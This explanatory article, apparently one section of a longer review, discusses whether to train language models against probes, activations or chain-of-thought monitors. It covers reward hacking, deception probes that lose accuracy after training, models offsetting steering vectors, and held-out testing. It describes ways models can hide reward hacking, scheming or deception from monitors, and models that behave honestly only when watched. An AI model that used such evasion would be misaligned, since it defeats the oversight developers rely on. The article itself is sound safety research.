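*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, a paper from an ICML 2026 workshop, starts from the idea that a policy hacks because training has changed how it represents the task. Prompt KL regularization therefore applies the KL penalty to the tokens of the prompt instead of those of the response:

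λ · average over prompt positions t of KL( π(next token | x₁ … xₜ) ‖ πref(next token | x₁ … xₜ) )

A language model predicts the next token at every position of a prompt, though nobody uses those predictions. Keeping them close to the reference model's predictions makes training less likely to change how the model processes the prompt, while still allowing the response to change.

Across three tasks, hack rates stayed below 3%, compared with up to 100% in ordinary training, and accuracy on the real task was equal or better. Two further experiments support the explanation. Steering activations on the prompt combined low hacking with high accuracy better than steering activations on the response did, and swapping prompt activations between models could transfer or reduce hacking. This agrees with Shah and colleagues' finding that matching activations at a few tokens before the reasoning began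 could prevent jailbreaks.

The penalty depends only on output probabilities, so by the stricter version of the fixed-text test it isn't a representation-based signal. It is unclear whether the method would prevent hacks that a model discovers halfway through a long task from information that wasn't in the prompt. The method's advantage is that it needs no probe, labels or description of the hack.

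### Pressure on representations

Measurements by Grant and colleagues suggest that preventative steering does not disturb a model's representations any less than a penalty on a probe does, even though training gains nothing by lowering a score. After training on malicious answers with α = 2, the model's activations lay 7 units further from malice along v than those of the original model, because the model had learned to offset the vector and the offset remained after developers removed the vector. Training without steering had moved the activations 5.7 units towards malice. A monitor that used v would probably have rated the steered model as less malicious than the original, but the steered model still scored 33 for evil, whereas a model trained on ordinary answers scored 0.

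Bhalla and colleagues found a related problem when they tried to make models refuse harmful requests more often. During training, they steered on the preferred answer in each pair, and some of these answers complied with harmful requests. After training, adding the refusal vector changed the model's behaviour less than before, so steering had weakened the direction it relied on. A new vector computed from the trained model was also less effective, though the drop was smaller.

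They then steered towards refusal on the rejected answers. Some of these answers were refusals, which the vector could account for, so training put less pressure on the model to refuse less often. This version worked better and kept the refusal direction usable. Steering therefore puts less pressure on representations when it pushes towards behaviour already in the data than when it pushes against it.

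Riché and colleagues also tested supplying an unwanted concept during training on data that no model could fit without it. Every training answer was in French encoded with a letter-shifting cipher, and the goal was for the model to learn French but not the cipher. The researchers first trained an adapter on the cipher alone. They kept it attached and frozen while a second adapter learned from the encoded French, then removed the cipher adapter. The model learned to speak some French without reliably acquiring the cipher, although it had never seen an unencoded French word in training. Inoculation prompting failed here because no prompt could make the original model use the cipher.

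Removing the concept afterwards is harmless only if the model won't need it in deployment. The model didn't need the cipher, but one that helps people find fraud has to understand deception, and one that tests software has to look for loopholes. In a separate experiment, Ward and colleagues used GRAFT to fine-tune Qwen3-32B on coding examples, half of which contained hacks. When a prompt then told the model to look for ways around the intended solution, it never did so in 99 tasks, while the model before fine-tuning did in about 30%. The researchers note that this may be undesirable, because the model was no longer following the user's instructions.

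## Whether internal signals should be kept for testing

Training on internal signals can achieve its immediate aim and still leave developers worse off, because they may need those signals to check the finished model. Machine learning developers routinely keep some data out of training as a test set, because a high score on data the model has learned from is poor evidence that it will do well on anything else. Many safety researchers hope to treat interpretability (the study of what happens inside models) the same way, using it to audit models but never to train them.

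According to Tom McGrath of Goodfire, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed this plan in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the reward-hacking studies described earlier, considers the possible loss of this test the strongest concern about training on internals. He still wants more research on such training, as he explains in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026).

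### The argument for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stated the central claim in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022): "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." If developers penalise whatever a detector flags as a bad thought, training partly favours better thoughts and partly favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Yudkowsky also argues that a sufficiently aware AI could deceive people through its visible outputs, including about how capable it is, so they could not rely on its behaviour to learn what it was hiding.

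In March 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave the practice its popular name in a post called *The Most Forbidden Technique*. In the passage that Byrnes quotes, Mowshowitz tells developers to train an AI only on its output, and never on the method that produced the output or the technique used to analyse that method, because that technique is how they find out that a model is misbehaving. The rule applies to the chain of thought as well as to activations.

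The argument for keeping internal signals for testing is that developers need some measure of good behaviour that training has not optimised, because optimising a measure makes it less reliable. On this view, once a capable model can write misleading text, its activations are the only remaining source of evidence. If training makes one way of reading them unreliable, developers cannot count on another way still working.

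Yudkowsky doesn't claim that an intact test would solve the problem, because discovering a dangerous plan in one model doesn't show anyone how to build a model without such plans. He adds that nobody has a general method for giving a system the inner properties its developers choose. Supporters of training on internals can reply that they are trying to develop one.

### What a clean reading is worth

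Suppose that 20% of the models a developer trains are bad, meaning that they would deliberately deceive the developer, and that a probe flags 90% of bad models and 5% of good ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are bad and 800 are good. The probe fails to flag 20 of the bad models and 760 of the good ones, so a model it doesn't flag has a 20 in 780 chance of being bad, or about 2.6%.

Now suppose the developer trains on the probe's score. This halves the number of bad models, but the probe then catches only 40% of those that remain.

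| Training and test | Bad models in 1,000 | Bad models that pass | Good models that pass | Chance that a passing model is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe used only for testing, catches 90% | 200 | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| Same probe used for training and testing, catches 40% | 100 | 60 | 855 | 6.6% |
| One probe used for training, a held-out probe that catches 90% used for testing | 100 | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |

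In the second row, training has made the models better on average, but a model that passes the probe is more than twice as likely to be bad as one that passes in the first row. With these numbers, training on the probe reduces that risk only if the probe still catches more than 77.5% of bad models afterwards.

The calculation also assumes that the developer will act on an alarm. A developer who would release the model regardless of the probe's result should prefer to train on the probe, because that cuts the chance of releasing a bad model from 20% to 10%.

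Acting on alarms can also make a test less reliable. Suppose that one training recipe in five always produces bad models, and that the developer reruns the same recipe until a model passes. If the probe's misses are independent, a model that passes has a 4.5% chance of being bad when the developer allows two attempts, and a 14% chance with ten. A developer should therefore look for the cause of an alarm and change the recipe instead of rerunning it. Even so, ten tests put far less pressure on a probe than training does, since training can use millions of the probe's scores.

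Experiments have measured some of these quantities for behaviours that researchers can check directly. In the coding run with the lowered threshold, for instance, the share of hacks the probe caught fell by nearly half, a somewhat smaller drop than in the example. Researchers have also measured false alarms and how often a penalty stops a model from learning to hack. These measurements don't show how often ordinary training would produce a model that schemes against its developers, or what share of such models any probe would catch. The 20% and the 90% in the example are therefore the least certain numbers for the case that worries critics most.

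### Whether any measure stays untouched

All alignment training optimises some imperfect measure. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) gives examples such as fine-tuning on answers that people consider good and reinforcement learning on the ratings of a human or AI judge. If such training is acceptable, developers have to decide which measures to train on and which to keep for testing. Nanda observes that, by convention, developers may train on behaviour but not on the chain of thought, and nobody bothers to train on activations. He sees no fundamental reason to treat behaviour and activations differently, and thinks the right choice depends on facts not yet established.

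According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth opposes training even against detectors of bad outputs, because this rewards bad behaviour that looks good and leaves the problems that are hardest to find. His position is consistent, but it would rule out most of the methods developers now use to make models helpful and honest.

A commenter under Nanda's post defends the usual distinction on the grounds that activations produce the chain of thought, which shapes the answer. A developer who trains on answers can still check the chain of thought, and then the activations behind it. But if the developer trains on the activations and the warning signs disappear, there is nothing earlier to check.

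This is a good reason to be more careful with activations than with answers. However, training can make a measure less reliable even when the measure isn't part of the training signal. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training on outputs alone can make a model's reasoning less revealing, and deception probes can lose accuracy during reinforcement learning that doesn't use them. Developers therefore need to recheck even measures they have never trained on.

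People also disagree about whether it is essential to keep a measure out of training. One defender of training on proxies points out that parents don't usually avoid teaching their children how to behave in some situations just to save those situations as tests. The comparison is weak because parents watch their children for years and know from their own experience how children think, while developers have much less to go on if a test fails.

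### How much damage to expect

Nanda expects the damage to depend on what else the model could learn. Gradient descent generally finds the solution that is easiest to learn. If a model can do well on a task only by defeating the probe, the probe has to withstand every method of defeating it that could emerge in training. If there is also an acceptable way to do well, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than that alternative is to learn. The hallucination experiment, where honest retractions earned high reward, and the coding task, where hacking spread most readily on hard problems, both fit this account.

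Researchers disagree about whether a probe in the reward is safer than a probe in the loss. Nanda is less worried about the reward, because training then doesn't differentiate through the probe. One of his commenters guesses that the reward is riskier, because differentiating through one probe will probably defeat only that probe, while reinforcement learning may teach the model something that defeats many. If the commenter is right, held-out probes would be less useful when the training probe is in the reward, even though the direct pressure is weaker there.

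Nanda cites ordinary reward models as a reassuring precedent. They work much like probes, and developers have used them without obvious harm to interpretability. But reward models don't read the policy's activations, so the precedent supports using probes on a frozen copy much more than using them on the policy itself.

The property being trained probably matters as well. Nanda speculates that developers could use a probe to train a model to write tidier code or adapt to a user's language and culture with little harm. He worries more about training against reward hacking, because it might make deception in general harder to detect. Some supporters of training on proxies would still use them against reward hacking and sloppy work, but not against scheming, since a developer who catches a model scheming should probably not deploy it at all. A critic replied that developers already lose evidence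 of misalignment from the chain of thought by making this kind of everyday improvement.

One proposal is to train on internal signals only once, after all other training. Its supporters reason by analogy with natural selection. If developers alternate between teaching new skills and penalising what a detector flags, each round produces new bad behaviours, and those the detector misses survive into the next. A single final round would select only among the behaviours already present. This might help with a filter that developers apply once, but a round of reinforcement learning has hundreds of steps, and the policy can change and face selection again at each one. Supporters would also evaluate the model before the final round, which gives a cleaner test but doesn't test the model that the final round produces.

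### Whether activations are the last place to look

The test-set argument is strongest for the earlier example of model B, which tells the truth only because it believes someone is watching. A reliable reading of that belief would be extremely valuable. But Nanda says he does not trust any existing lie detector. Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), and he regarded those uses as experimental and thought no important decision depended on them.

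Even a good detector might not persuade anyone by itself. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that people will take strong action only if the evidence includes behaviour they can understand. If a probe's score rises whenever a model gets a fake opportunity to escape, a sceptic can still dispute what the score means. The probe would be more useful if it helped researchers find an input that made the model do something plainly harmful.

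This lowers the standard an internal test has to meet. A probe with many false alarms may be good enough to decide where to search, because a person can check what the search turns up. This also means training could do serious harm without making the probe useless. If the probe no longer helps researchers find the worst cases, they may never see the behaviour that would have convinced people.

The loss need not be permanent, however. Training on internals affects only the trained model and any models built from it, so a developer who keeps an earlier checkpoint can return to it and try something else. This makes experiments on small research models fairly safe. But keeping a checkpoint does little to help someone decide whether to deploy the trained model, because that decision requires a test of the trained model itself.

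### Training with one tool and testing with another

Interpretability includes several techniques, and some may work when others fail. Nanda suggests that if training defeats linear probes, nonlinear ones may still work, and if all probes fail, activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, may too. A probe for one concept might also keep working after training defeats a probe for another. He is wary of giving up promising research because of untested assumptions about which of these would fail together.

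McGrath proposes using different techniques for training and testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run many times, whereas a developer can take the time to examine a model thoroughly before deployment. A developer might therefore train with sparse autoencoders, then test with activation oracles and AI agents that spend a long time investigating the model.

He also says this division has a limit, because the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts. Training that teaches a model to represent something differently could make several of them fail at once. This makes him more optimistic about flexible tools such as activation oracles. He calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them in a frontier training run.

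In the earlier calculation, the risk after a clean reading depends heavily on whether the held-out probe differs from the training probe. If they share enough weaknesses that the held-out probe catches only half of the remaining bad models, that risk is 5.5% instead of 1.2%. This is worse than the 2.6% the developer would have had without training on internals.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has proposed a narrower rule than Mowshowitz's, under which developers should keep some measure that they don't train on and shouldn't train on anything remotely similar to it. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 literature review on LessWrong, adopts this rule as the real limit. The rule doesn't forbid training on any particular kind of measure in advance, but developers must still have suitable measures left for testing.

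The phrase "remotely similar" is hard to apply. According to the review, two measures can be related because they miss the same cases from the start, or because both get worse when training optimises one of them. Comparing them before training can reveal only the first problem. The review's author and others at the research group Aether are studying how closely different monitors are related.

The review proposes reserving the "Most Forbidden Technique" label for training that violates certain conditions. Apart from held-out measures, its case for acceptable use rests mainly on three conditions. First, the training algorithm shouldn't differentiate through the probe. Second, the KL penalty and the penalty for flagged rollouts should be strong enough to favour honest policies. Taufeeque and colleagues achieved this in all four models they studied without reducing the share of tasks solved.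 Third, an honest policy that earns a high reward should be easy to find. Developers can check the first condition by reading their code, but they may not know whether the other two hold until they have trained the model.

Some evidence suggests that one internal measure can fail while another still works. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained a model by ordinary reinforcement learning on a task it could cheat at, the AUC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. A new probe fitted to examples from the task still had an AUC of 1.00. The activations therefore still differed between cheating and honest work, but no longer along the direction the general probes used.

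That result is encouraging for a developer who already knows what to look for, since fitting the new probe required labelled examples of the cheating. It is much less encouraging for an audit meant to find unknown problems, because such an audit would naturally use the general probes, which failed even though they had never contributed to the reward.

### Frozen probes and retrained probes

Nanda considers it more dangerous to refit a probe periodically, to keep up with changes in the model's activations, than to leave it frozen. If the probe is frozen, he expects that researchers could probably fit a new one after training, as they could in the toxicity study. But if developers retrain the probe every 100 steps and keep penalising its score, training would favour models that no probe of that kind can read. He concedes that retraining would probably also make the method more effective.

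A commenter challenged this by distinguishing three outcomes: the model may improve without changing how it represents the property, change the representation in a way that a new probe can still read, or change it so that no new probe can read it. Nanda accepts the risk of the third outcome when he trains against a frozen probe. The commenter saw no reason why the third outcome would become much more likely once the second has occurred, because a model that has moved a property to another readable direction may do so again.

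Nanda replied that repeated retraining puts much more pressure on readability. Both points can be right. If each retraining had a 5% chance of destroying readability, the risk would be 14% after three retrainings and 64% after 20. At one retraining per 100 steps, the hallucination experiment would have needed only three, but a long run at a frontier developer might need many more.

There is little evidence on this. According to the July 2026 review, Taufeeque and colleagues found that periodic retraining made little difference to how often policies were honest. That suggests the benefit may be small, but it doesn't show how readable a model would be after a much longer run.

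The same commenter proposed recomputing the probe at every step and differentiating through the calculation. In its simplest form, the probe's direction would be

w_θ = average h_θ (deceptive texts) − average h_θ (honest texts)

If the model moved the property from the first number in its activations to the second, w_θ would move with it, so the change would not hide the property from the probe. But suppose the activation is a single number, which is 0 for all honest texts and, for deceptive texts, −1 half the time and 1 the other half. The two averages are equal, so w_θ is zero and the linear probe detects no difference, although squaring the number separates the texts perfectly. The commenter doubts that training would often produce such an arrangement. Nanda is concerned that continued pressure on readability would make it more likely.

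### Whether chains of thought deserve stricter protection

The July 2026 review favors training on probes over training on chain-of-thought monitors, partly because people already rely on reading chains of thought. But activations come earlier in the causal chain than the written reasoning and might reveal what the text conceals, which suggests keeping them for testing instead. The first argument is based on the chain of thought's current usefulness, and the second on the possible usefulness of activations later.

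At present, keeping the chain of thought out of training is easier to defend than keeping internal signals out. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) explains that standard frontier models cannot reason at length without writing their reasoning down. A monitor can therefore catch harms that require complex reasoning, although it will miss those that don't. Research at OpenAI has also shown that training against such a monitor can remove the signs of misconduct without removing the misconduct itself. Nanda also considers the chain of thought easier to defend, because everyone can see that it is useful, while the only important use of internals demonstrated so far is probes for misuse.

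One reply is that losing the chain of thought as a check might be acceptable if other reliable methods remained, and that the serious mistake would be to train on every reliable method until none was left. But a developer can't yet be confident that another method would be an adequate replacement.

Protecting either internal signals or the chain of thought for testing may also require some protection for the other. A probe penalty changes what a model writes, including its chain of thought if it reasons before answering. The review's author acknowledges this but considers the effects observed so far easy to notice by reading the text. A developer who trains on a probe should therefore check whether the chain of thought has become less informative, rather than assume it remains an independent test.

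### Compassion as a counterexample

Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that straightforwardly training language models on internal signals is almost certainly a very bad idea. He would make an exception only if interpretability were good enough to detect any bad thought, which he considers unlikely. But he thinks the human brain does something similar without destroying the signal it depends on.

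His example is compassion. A person can feel distress on learning that a faraway friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to the person's beliefs about the friend, and not just to what the person sees or hears. In the terms of this debate, the brain uses a reading from inside the person's model of the world as a reward.

Byrnes explains this by separating beliefs from desires. In his simplified picture, a set of beliefs b describes a thought or a plan, and desires assign it a value:

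value = d·b

Rewards train the weights that represent desires, while prediction errors train the beliefs. Rewards therefore change what a person wants and does, but they don't directly rewrite the beliefs that the reward system reads. For example, someone who hopes that a friend is well gets no lasting relief from imagining it, because contrary evidence will correct the belief.

On 13 February 2026, Byrnes added a correction. Suppose a system with this separation already has two deceptive plans, and a probe detects only one. If the system happens to try the other, the reward will make it repeat that plan more often. A plan that only partly avoids the probe may also earn some reward, and the system can then improve it step by step. The separation stops the reward from directly creating such a plan among the beliefs, but the system can still choose one that is already there.

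The correction makes the brain's arrangement look much like the standard policy gradient, which also reinforces whatever text a probe overrates. Byrnes still considers the brain-like design far less clearly doomed than the same approach in language models. A language model doesn't store beliefs and desires separately or update them in separate ways, and a reward can alter the weights that produce the activations a probe reads.

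A frozen copy of the language model provides part of this separation, because the reward doesn't train the network that produces it. But as the example of models A and B showed, a frozen copy can't reveal a belief that doesn't appear in the policy's text.

A commenter suggested using gradient routing to send rewards based on internals only to the weights responsible for desires. This would be closer to what Byrnes describes, but it isn't clear that a language model has such weights, or that developers could create them without making the model less capable. Training might also influence the protected weights indirectly.

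Others doubt the analogy. One commenter thought the brain's method might work because an accurate model of other people is useful for so many purposes. Byrnes replied that usefulness doesn't protect the connection between a belief and the reward. People who find eye contact overwhelming, for example, may learn to avoid it and still understand perfectly well that someone is angry with them, but that belief no longer triggers the reaction. Another commenter doubted that the brain has a dedicated system for anything as complicated as caring about other people's mental states. Byrnes claims only that the design deserves study, and he accepts that it may not work.

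### Who has to prove what

Much of the disagreement is about what developers should do while the evidence is incomplete. A commenter under Nanda's post argues that developers currently have the burden of proof backwards, because they assume a useful method doesn't teach a model to hide misbehaviour until someone proves otherwise. The commenter fears that developers would adopt a method that appeared to solve reward hacking even if nobody had a trustworthy held-out detector to confirm the result.

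Nanda thinks critics could easily show whether a method makes a detector less reliable, and he considers such research a high priority. But he would also require them to show either that the method fails at its job or that the detector was useful for something important. This standard is hard to meet for a detector whose main value lies in the future, because nobody can demonstrate that value yet. It would be more reasonable to ask the developer to show, before deployment, that a held-out measure still works on the trained model.

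Nanda suspects that people who oppose even the research believe both that training on internals would probably be harmful if developers used it and that research makes such use more likely. He doubts the second belief, because changing a frontier developer's training software would take a lot of work. A commenter disagreed, estimating that adding a probe to reinforcement learning would take a few days at most and use very little memory or computing power. Nanda accepted that this version would be easier, but still expected developers to adopt it only for a significant gain. If so, the engineering work is unlikely to stop developers from using a method that works well.

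In February 2026, Nanda wrote that he would be "very surprised" to see these methods in frontier training in the near future. He works at a frontier developer, so his forecast is informed, but it isn't a commitment by any company. McGrath has said he would endorse such methods in a frontier training run only after someone had found a strong solution for keeping training and testing separate. He considers leading developers unlikely customers for Goodfire's tools but has not ruled out selling to them.

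The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI developers, has published more specific guidance on the chain of thought. It recommends that, other things being equal, developers prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice". The guidance does not ban such training, and because it concerns chains of thought, it would not by itself stop a developer from using a probe in the reward.

Developers may accidentally train on a measure they meant to keep for testing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic more than once exposed chains of thought to the training signal by mistake. Developers can accidentally put optimization pressure on a held-out measure in many other ways, for example by training on examples that closely resemble their tests. A rule that allows some internal signals in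 training and reserves others for testing would therefore need a reliable record of which signals, data and checkpoints each training run used.
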